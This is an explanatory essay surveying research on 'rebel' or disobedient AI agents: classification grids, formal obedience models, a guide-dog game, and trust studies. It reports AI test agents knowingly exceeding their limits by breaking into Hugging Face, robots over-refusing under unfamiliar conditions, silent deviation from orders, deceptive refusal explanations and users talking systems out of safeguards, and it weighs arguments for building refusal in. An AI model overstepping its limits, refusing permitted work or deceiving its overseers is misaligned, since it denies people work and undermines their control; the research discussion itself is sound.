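*Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha, 2019) applies the framework to characters in a story. Smith, a prisoner whom the game controls, wants to clear his name. The warden, whom the player controls, agrees to help him get a trial, and Smith takes part in the warden's embezzlement. The warden then denies Smith the trial because he would rather retire rich. The story has two versions, and the warden's retirement plan fails in both. In one, Smith takes revenge by slipping errors into the accounts. In the other, he seeks justice by reporting the scheme to the tax authority, which gets the warden convicted.

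The definitions are based on how the steps of a plan depend on one another. Two steps are linked when the earlier one makes a fact true that the later one needs. For example, approving the trial allows Smith to testify. An action threatens the link if it makes that fact false before the later step happens. An agent betrays another when it threatens a link in their shared plan while pursuing a different goal. It takes revenge when it threatens the plan of an agent that earlier made it reconsider its own plan. An agent that seeks justice has a broader goal and wants the offender to face justice in whatever form the prevailing value system provides.

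Amos-Binks and colleagues class all three as explicit, inward and reactive, although they swap the names of the first two dimensions. Their reasons are:

- The behaviours are explicit because they have observable effects and don't stay in the agent's mind.
- They are inward because the agent changes its own behaviour instead of preventing someone else's.
- Betrayal is reactive because the warden rejects a cooperation he had agreed to, and the other two are reactive because they respond to what the warden did.

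Betrayal is in the right cell because the warden refuses Smith's request for a trial, which is plain non-compliance. This reason is simpler than the one they give. But the warden is the player's character, so the rebel here is human, whereas Aha and Coman define rebel agents as AI agents.

Revenge looks misplaced on every dimension, because the 2017 definitions better describe it as implicit, outward and proactive, the opposite of its labels. It is implicit because Smith hides the errors from the warden, as Amos-Binks and colleagues note. It is outward because he aims to foil the warden. If changing one's own behaviour were enough to make a rebellion inward, the patrol robot that corrects its partner would be inward too, since it starts talking. It is proactive because the warden asked nothing of Smith when denying him the trial, and Aha and Coman treat objections to conduct, as opposed to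 requests, as proactive. Aha co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the framework can't explain the difference.

Amos-Binks and colleagues say the framework doesn't cover a "chain of rebellion", in which one rebellion causes the next, as when Smith and the warden swap the roles of rebel and Interactor after the betrayal. They also suspect that revenge falls outside the framework's scope, because Aha and Coman had in mind constructive rebellion, meaning rebellion in support of something.

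### The filled grid

The next table lists each case with the cell its classifiers chose, or the most likely cell if nobody has classified it. It also includes the patrol robot and a nudge too subtle for the person to notice.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Inward, reactive | Episodes 1, 2, 4 and 6; robot at the edge; hand-held tool; weed-spraying drone; Nonadaptive drone; betrayal, revenge and justice | Adaptive drone |
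| Inward, proactive | Episode 5 | Episode 3 |
| Outward, reactive | | |
| Outward, proactive | Episodes 5 and 7; patrol robot; drone that warns another drone | Unnoticed nudge |

Eleven of the eighteen cases are in one cell, the ordinary refusal of an order. Hardly anyone would sort several of these differently, such as the child's "no" and the robot at the edge. Most placements outside that cell are open to argument. The grid is therefore most dependable for ordinary refusals, which people could recognise without it.

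Much of the uncertainty comes from the word "implicit". If "explicit" means visible, as it does for Boggs and colleagues and roughly for Amos-Binks and colleagues, then every case in the right-hand column moves to the left. Only unexpressed disagreement would belong in the right-hand column, and that is hardly rebellion, so the grid would shrink to four usable cells.

The two cells for outward, reactive rebellion are empty for a different reason. Aha and Coman define initiation by who began the interaction, but they add that a proactive rebel objects to something other than a specific request. These two tests usually give the same result, but they differ in the proofreading example, where the manager began the exchange but the assistant isn't objecting to his request. Under the second test, the cells will be nearly empty by definition, because a request usually concerns the agent's own behavior,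 and rejecting it is inward rebellion.

The clearest way to fill them is with a case that is both inward and outward. Suppose the assistant that refuses to send phishing emails also tells the user to give up the fraud. The refusal is inward and the advice is outward, and both respond to the user's request. The hand-held tool would also go here if its case is read as outward.

Initiation also causes disagreement over the guide dog's refusal, which Mirsky and Stone call proactive although it answers a command.

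A few cases fit no cell because they have no Interactor. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) proposes "internal" rebellion as a remedy for bias in AI. The first level of such a system would rank possible outputs by the statistics of its training data, and the second would check them against norms, much as people can veto their own learned responses. The second level opposes the first, but both are parts of one agent. The rebellion would be outward if the first level were treated as the Interactor, and inward if the whole system were treated as the rebel.

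### What the grid leaves out

Cases in the same cell can differ in ways that matter more to a user than who spoke first. The table pairs some cases from the cell for explicit, inward and reactive rebellion, and lists what Coman and Aha's 2018 article offers for telling them apart. The entries on motives and design follow Mirsky and Stone's account of the article.

| Missing distinction | Two cases in the same cell | What the 2018 article adds |
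|---|---|---|
| Reason | Smith's revenge; Smith's pursuit of justice | A list of purposes, including ethics, safety and correct execution of tasks |
| Party served | Cara declines a job for her own sake; she refuses a task for her team's | Whether the motives are altruistic or egoistic |
| Sincerity | An assistant says it won't bring a beer; it falsely says there is none left | Whether the agent's account is sincere or deceptive |
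| Designed or unplanned | A drone stops because of a directive; a chatbot refuses a harmless request that its developers wanted it to accept | Whether designers meant the agent to be able to rebel |

The 2018 article touches on all four, though not equally well. Coman and Aha list purposes as examples but don't classify rebellion by reason. They mention sincerity in connection with the stories an agent tells to support its rebellion, so it applies only when the agent explains itself. The division into altruistic and egoistic motives separates Cara's fourth episode from her sixth, but it groups a guide dog protecting its handler with Cara protecting her teammates, even though only the dog serves the party it refuses.

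The 2018 scheme also covers whether the agent itself intends to rebel, separately from what its designers intended. According to METR, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face knew that they were exceeding their limits, although nobody had designed them to do so. Conversely, the designers of the delivery drone that avoids water could have given it that preference, but the drone doesn't know that its detour defies anyone's wishes. According to Mirsky and Stone, Coman and Aha's category even includes unintentional disobedience, such as a robot misunderstanding a command. Arnold and colleagues would exclude that case, and the grid supports excluding it because a robot that mishears "stop" has no objection to express, so neither value of expression applies.

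The grid also omits what happens to the original order. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe their moral rebel agents by four features: taking on the assigned task, acting on unexpected opportunities, respecting norms, and preserving the commitment to the assigned task. The utilitarian-deontic agent has only the first three, while the dutiful agent has all four. Both make unannounced detours to help victims nobody assigned, so the three dimensions don't distinguish them. Yet the dutiful agent saved its assigned victim much more often. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues don't offer the four features as an exhaustive analysis of moral reasoning, but the fourth separates agents that a user would want to tell apart.

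Adding every missing distinction to the grid would make it unmanageable. Each distinction with two values doubles the number of cells, so adding party served, sincerity, the designers' intention and the agent's intention would take the grid from 8 cells to 128, and adding reasons would enlarge it further. A designer could more easily use the distinctions as a checklist, answering only the questions that matter for a particular machine.

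### Would two people agree?

Aha and Coman do not report testing whether people sorting the same cases independently would choose the same cells, and neither do the researchers who apply their framework in these papers. Boggs and colleagues classified their own agents, as did Amos-Binks and colleagues.

Amos-Binks and colleagues propose an evaluation in which readers of the prison story would rate the answers to twelve questions on a four-point scale. For instance, "Because the warden wanted to retire rich" should score well as a reason for denying the trial, and "Because he wanted to exonerate Smith" should score badly. The ratings would show whether readers understood the betrayal, but not whether they would call it reactive.

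A proper test would have to allow for how lopsided the cases are. Suppose that two raters each call nine cases in ten explicit, picking them at random. They would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. Two raters who agreed on 85 per cent of these cases would have a kappa of only about 0.17. The test would be informative only if it included many detours, nudges and conditional refusals, and few cases like the child who says no.

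## Should rebellion be designed in?

Aha and Coman think people should build machines that refuse. In their 2017 paper, subtitled "Changing the Narrative", they blame science fiction for the bad reputation of machine rebellion and call for stories in which the rebel machine is the protagonist.

### The argument and its gaps

Aha and Coman begin with human protest. Cara has a defensible purpose in each of her seven episodes, and they describe her rebellion as mainly in support of something, such as her users' safety or what she believes to be true. They call this a "positive no", a phrase from William Ury. They then ask whether such attitudes are less necessary or less welcome when the rebel is artificial. They answer that every member of a team of humans and machines should care about safety, ethical behaviour and solidarity, and should therefore resist actions that undermine them.

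They don't set out the argument in steps, but their remarks on information, explanation and trust suggest roughly this:

1. The person giving the orders sometimes lacks information that the agent has.
2. The agent can judge when that information matters enough to object.
3. If the agent objects openly, people can correct the order, or correct the agent.
4. The capacity to rebel is therefore worth building.

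The claim about information is easy to accept, since a warehouse robot may see an obstacle that its operator can't. The claim about judgement needs much more support than Aha and Coman give it. They point to programs that already depart from plans or refuse tasks, but a program that can refuse may still do so at the wrong times. The claim about correction holds only if people have time to respond and can tell a good objection from a bad one.

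The conclusion also goes further than the premises. An agent that reports what it knows and then obeys gives people the information they need to change the order. Refusing is better only if the person can't respond in time, would wrongly insist on the order, or wants something that would harm somebody else. A guide dog that stops at the kerb is an example of the first case. Briggs and colleagues rely on harm and broken norms when they call it critical for robots to be able to reject some commands. Aha and Coman count both protest and refusal as rebellion, so their argument can seem to support the two equally, but it supports protest better.

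They add that rebellion is "a necessary and, we believe, unavoidable step in AI development". If rebellion is unavoidable, researchers have a good reason to study it, but that doesn't make it desirable.

### Obeying a person who makes mistakes

Two mathematical models test parts of the argument. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, compares a robot that follows every order with one that tries to work out what the person wants. The robot shares the person's goal but doesn't know what it is. In each round the person gives an order, and the robot decides whether to follow it.

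The value of an action *a* in state *s* is

*R*(*s*, *a*) = θᵀφ(*s*, *a*)

where φ lists the features of the action and θ records how much the person cares about each one. The robot has to infer θ from her orders. This is difficult because she makes mistakes, ordering each action with a probability proportional to

exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*; θ) / β)

Here *Q* is the action's value to her and β measures how error-prone she is. When β is close to zero she almost always orders the best action, and when it is very large she orders at random.

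Suppose, for example, that tea is worth 4 to her and coffee is worth 2. If β is 2, she orders tea about 73 per cent of the time. A robot that has worked out her preference brings tea every time, even when she orders coffee. This gains her 2 points each time she orders coffee, or an average of 0.54 points per order.

Milli and colleagues call this average gain the autonomy advantage, Δ:

Δ = E[*R*(*s*, robot's action) − *R*(*s*, person's order)]

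An obedient robot always has Δ = 0. The paper proves that the best possible robot, which acts on its average estimate of θ given the orders so far, never has a negative Δ, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. A more error-prone person eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less reliable evidence.

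This is a good argument for disobedience, but it differs from Aha and Coman's. The person in the model has all the information about the drinks but makes a mistake, and the robot corrects her because it chooses more consistently than she does. The robot also silently brings tea to someone who asked for coffee, which is quiet deviation, so the model doesn't support the claim that open objections help people correct course.

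The proof also assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose she wants coffee after a bad night, but the robot's model leaves out how she slept. The robot will treat those orders as mistakes and bring tea on the mornings when she wants coffee. Milli and colleagues warn that the autonomy advantage can become "the rebellion regret".

They simulated this problem with ten possible actions and a person whose β was 2. A robot that was missing features disobeyed more often than it should have, and Δ could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still reached the full advantage in the end. These robots follow an order only if some possible θ would make that order the best choice, and with more features, this is true of more orders. If no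 such θ exists, the robot refuses the order, even if it is the first one it receives.

How the robot estimates θ also matters. One method chooses the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. A robot using this method follows the first order whenever any other robot of the same kind would, and it acts the same even if its value for β is wrong. The theoretically best robot may act differently if its β is wrong.

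Milli and colleagues use the first property to detect missing features. Their robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed the order if it had seen no others. With the right features, the answer should almost always be yes. If it is often no, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and continues to obey. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't. However, the check runs only at the start and the model assumes that preferences never change, so the robot wouldn't notice if the person developed a taste for coffee in the winter.

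They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience for now. An agent's judgement is only as good as its model of the person, and a designer rarely knows what that model leaves out.

### A guide that can see the traffic

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) centres on the difference in information missing from that model. The game has a leader, modelled on a blind handler, and a follower, modelled on a guide dog. On each turn the leader proposes an action, which happens only if the follower obeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes. An action may reach the leader's goal, harm the leader, or do neither. The follower can tell which, but the leader can recognise only actions that reach the goal and can't tell harmful actions from those that do neither. The game ends when the leader reaches the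 goal or comes to harm.

Hornig and Mirsky also give a version for training programs, with these rewards:

| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| The leader reaches the goal | +1 | 0 |
| The leader comes to harm | −1 | −1 |
| The follower blocks a harmful action | 0 | +1 |
| The follower blocks a harmless action | 0 | −1 |

In a one-turn game, if some action reaches the goal, the leader proposes it and the follower obeys. If no action does, the follower blocks harmful proposals and allows the others, and the leader gets nothing regardless of what it proposes.

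Longer games can contain what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of states where the leader stays safe forever but can't reach the goal, and where every action that leads out is harmful. The follower would prefer to be in a trap, because it earns a point for every harmful proposal it blocks. The leader can prevent this by repeatedly proposing the action that reaches the goal, since the follower loses a point each time it refuses. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that if the goal is reachable and both sides play their best, the leader reaches it in a finite number of turns.

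That result seems to require a handler who knows the way, even though he can't see the traffic. A handler who gave up after two refusals could end up in a trap. Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that the follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, because its designer can then concentrate on safety. But the follower then benefits from danger and gains nothing from a safe arrival, so only the leader's persistence keeps the two moving.

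The game supports a minimal form of the claim about correction. Since a follower playing well blocks only harmful actions, the leader can infer from each refusal that the proposed action was dangerous, even though the follower can't speak. This inference becomes unreliable once the follower makes mistakes, as Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge real systems do. They also assume that the environment never changes. A crossing that is dangerous now will always be dangerous, so the guide can't wait for a car to pass, as guide dogs ordinarily do. Hornig and Mirsky didn't test the game with people or trained programs.

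### Do people trust a robot that refuses?

If refusing made people distrust a robot, they might stop using it even when its refusals were right. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, tested this with a written scenario about two warehouse robots. Both robots move a pallet to an empty area when told to. The next order would put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One robot says "Okay" and blocks the exit. The other says it can't because doing so would violate safety regulations.

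Briggs and Wasylyshyn recruited 60 volunteers through email lists at two US Navy centres, and 55 of them passed enough attention checks to be included. Every participant rated both robots. The table gives the average scores.

| Measure | Range | Robot that obeys | Robot that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance | 0 to 5 | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals | 0 to 5 | 3.46 | 4.26 |
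| Willingness to rely on it | 1 to 7 | 2.86 | 4.38 |
| Trust perception scale | 11 steps | 8.63 | 9.63 |
| "Trustworthy" (one question) | 0 to 5 | 2.84 | 3.75 |

All five differences were statistically significant. Among the questions about reliance, the refusing robot gained most on those about difficult situations, such as whether participants would want it with them for a very hard task. On the trust perception scale, it gained most for providing appropriate information. Although participants trusted the refusing robot more, their desire for a good way to monitor its decisions was about the same as for the other robot.

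These results show that people approve of a refusal when they know it is right. Participants read that the location was in front of an emergency exit, and they saw what the other robot did. Briggs and Wasylyshyn had not yet tested robots that refuse without good reason or miss a hazard, and they warn that such errors could reduce trust in a robot more than good refusals increase it.

The human study behind *When Robots Say No* has a similar limit. Its 54 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, each read ten scenarios in which a robot received a risky order. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust rating was 2.84 for robots that obeyed, 6.11 for robots that refused with concern for people, and 6.20 for robots that refused and proposed something safer. Since every order was clearly risky, a robot that refused everything would have scored just as well.

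Other research suggests that people care more about what a robot decides than about whether it refuses. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite a study by Malle and Phillips, who found that people's trust in a robot depends on whether its choice matches their own moral views. If a robot refuses to bring an alcoholic a beer, his sister may therefore trust it more while he trusts it less.

People can also trust a robot's objection too much. *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024) describes an experiment with simulated life-or-death decisions. About two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds when it disagreed with them, although the researchers had told them its advice could be wrong. The advice was random. This is a serious problem for the claim that objections let people correct course, because these people moved towards an answer no better than chance.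 An objection is useful only if it leads people to check, so robots should give reasons that people can verify, such as the location of the exit.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the agent may judge wrongly. Mirsky discusses HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which overrides its crew's instructions and endangers them because obeying them conflicts with keeping the mission secret. HAL has information that the crew lacks, so it fits the first step of Aha and Coman's argument, but its judgement is poor.

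In the simulations in *When Robots Say No*, robots that could refuse commands showed worse judgement in unfamiliar conditions. A robot that always obeyed caused harm on 70.2 per cent of risky commands. Four robots trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward, caused harm on fewer than 2 per cent when they worked with the kinds of simulated people they had trained with. With unfamiliar people and disturbed conditions, that figure rose to between 8.3 and 11.4 per cent, and the robots refused about 26 to 31 times per episode, up from 14 to 17.

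One response is to have the agent ask before it refuses. When researchers took away one robot's ability to ask for clarification or propose an alternative, its F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.46. This score is high only if the robot refuses most of the commands it should refuse and few of the others. Asking also gives the person a chance to explain the command.

Mirsky suggests that researchers in the early stages study agents whose objectives fully match those of their teammates, define clearly where the agents may act autonomously, and leave ultimate control with human designers. These restrictions are sensible, although the first assumes away much of the difficulty. Mirsky also points out that users could exploit the capacity to disobey by persuading a system to disobey its own safeguards. She proposes a second layer of protection against this, but doesn't say how it would work.

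Another objection is that refusing makes an agent less predictable. On individual questions, Briggs and Wasylyshyn's participants gave the obedient robot higher scores for performing exactly as instructed (by 2.18 points on the 11-step scale), following directions (by 1.80) and being predictable (by 0.76). Predictability scores varied so much that a gap of 0.76 among 55 people could easily be chance, but Briggs and Wasylyshyn's earlier experiment, *Trusting a Disobedient Robot* (2025), also found lower predictability scores for the disobedient robot.

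The best answer is that people can predict a refusal if they know the rule behind it. Anyone who has heard the second robot's explanation can guess how it will treat the next emergency exit. This works for an agent with a few stable rules, but much less well for one that weighs many factors each time. The timing of explanations also matters. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which operators trusted a system more, and performed better, when they could ask for information as needed instead of receiving a fixed sequence of explanations.

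The deceptive counternarratives that Coman and Aha allow are harder to excuse, because they also undermine trust in honest explanations. But the case for rebellion depends on open objections, not deception, and a false reason for rebelling leads people to correct the wrong thing. A designer can therefore accept that case and still prohibit lying, at least outside games.

A robot that refuses an order can mislead people even when the reason it gives is true. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) imagine a robot whose user tells it to fetch a colleague's backpack so that she can guess his password. The robot's arms are too weak to carry a backpack, but if it gives only that reason, it implies that a stronger robot would have helped. After asking people to choose between responses to orders that were both wrong and difficult, the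 researchers concluded that a robot should always include the moral reason, whether or not it also mentions its limits.

A more fundamental objection is that comparing robots with people is misleading. *The Technology of Outrage* warns that words such as "belief" and "intention" suggest abilities that programs lack. Unlike programs, people have a conscience, which makes them think longer about decisions that matter, and society can punish them. When Cara stops work on a flawed product, her supervisor has reason to think she means it because she is risking her job. A robot's refusal isn't evidence of conviction, because the robot risks nothing by refusing.

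Aha and Coman partly accept this, saying that machine rebellion can't replicate human protest in every respect and doesn't need to. The argument from information doesn't depend on the comparison with human protest, because a robot that has seen a blocked exit is worth listening to even if it has no conscience. The comparison mainly supports the more human motives for rebellion, such as self-actualization and social justice. Without it, a designer can still build in rebellion for plainer purposes, such as safety and the correct execution of tasks.

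The last objection is to the word "rebellion", which alarms people. Aha and Coman wanted to change what the word brings to mind, but many later researchers have chosen other terms. Mirsky writes of "intelligent disobedience", Briggs and Wasylyshyn of "constructive disobedience", and Slavkovik and colleagues of "responsible non-compliance". Mirsky says that a guide dog's refusal is not a sign of defiance. The milder terms are better for a designer explaining a product to users, because they describe a robot's refusal to block an exit without suggesting that it has turned against anyone.

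### After the unauthorized actions of 2026

The objection to the word "rebellion" became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found that the agents knowingly exceeded their limits, which is evidence against the claim that agents can judge when to depart from their instructions. They weren't acting for anyone's safety, and they didn't openly dispute the limits, so nobody had a chance to respond.

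Yet some agents declined to take part, much as Aha and Coman would want. An agent that reported that its task was impossible and stopped would also have been a constructive rebel. The incident therefore strengthens the case for one kind of rebellion, in which agents can object, decline or report that a task can't be done, and weakens the case for another, in which they may exceed their limits whenever they think they have a good reason. Mirsky's warehouse robot, which breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire, has an excellent reason, but its designer would have to be sure that it could tell good reasons from bad ones.

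Nobody had designed the test agents to exceed their limits, so leaving rebellion out of a design doesn't guarantee obedience. It is an open question whether training an agent to question orders would also make it readier to question its limits, and we can't settle it by studying the small planning programs in this literature. A directive in R-HTN can only forbid a state. A language model that has learned to weigh instructions might also weigh its safeguards, which is the weakness Mirsky describes.

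### The workshops

Researchers have developed the idea largely through a series of workshops. In 2022, Arnold and colleagues' paper on obeying and disobeying appeared alongside another on robots that fail on purpose as a culturally appropriate form of disobedience. By 2024 the topic had its own event, "Rebellion and Disobedience in Human-Robot Interaction", at a conference on human-robot interaction.

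RaD-AI (2025), a one-day workshop on rebellion and disobedience in AI, took place in Detroit on 20 May 2025, with Aha as a co-chair. Muñoz-Avila, Rizzo and Aha presented R-HTN there. The first session covered generative AI, including work on using GPT-4 to decide when a robot should reject a command. Other speakers discussed what should happen after a robot refuses a command, disobedience that improves a team's performance, and generating lies to model insider threats.

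The next year's workshop met in Paphos, Cyprus, on 26 May 2026, during the same conference at which Hornig and Mirsky published their game. The programme included the rescue agents from *Moral Rebel Agents*, work by Slavkovik and colleagues on responsible non-compliance, and a talk by Slavkovik and others on whistleblowing by machines. Paul Bello, who co-wrote *The Technology of Outrage*, gave a paper whose title claims that true disobedience requires moral agency, which would mean that none of the programs in this literature has truly disobeyed anyone.

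By then the discussion had moved from whether machines should ever refuse to how they should refuse and what refusing requires. The shift isn't strong evidence that the original argument has persuaded outsiders, because Aha, Briggs, Mirsky and Muñoz-Avila keep appearing as organisers or authors, and people who doubt the idea are less likely to attend.

### Systems that veto themselves

*The Technology of Outrage* describes a two-level system whose upper level can veto biased outputs from the lower one. Outside audits take time, and a system's decisions can change the data it later learns from, so a built-in monitor that works continuously could catch harm before an auditor arrives.

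Suppose a program that ranks job applicants has learned from past hiring to prefer people named Jared, as one real screening program did. The upper level would contain the norm that names mustn't affect the ranking, and would reject any list that broke it. Engineers could read and debate the norm, which they can't easily do with patterns spread across a trained model.

This fits Aha and Coman's argument better than it first appears. The upper level has a statement of what counts as fair, which the lower level lacks, and uses it to block an output that the lower level would have produced. Judgement is again the hard part, because a norm about names would miss a program that favoured the same applicants by their postcodes. The proposal also needs something like an open objection. If the upper level silently replaced each biased list, the employer would see only acceptable results and have no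 reason to repair the model underneath. A log of every rejected list, with the norm it broke, would let somebody correct the cause.

The design remains a proposal, so nobody has measured how often such a system would reject fair lists or let biased ones through.
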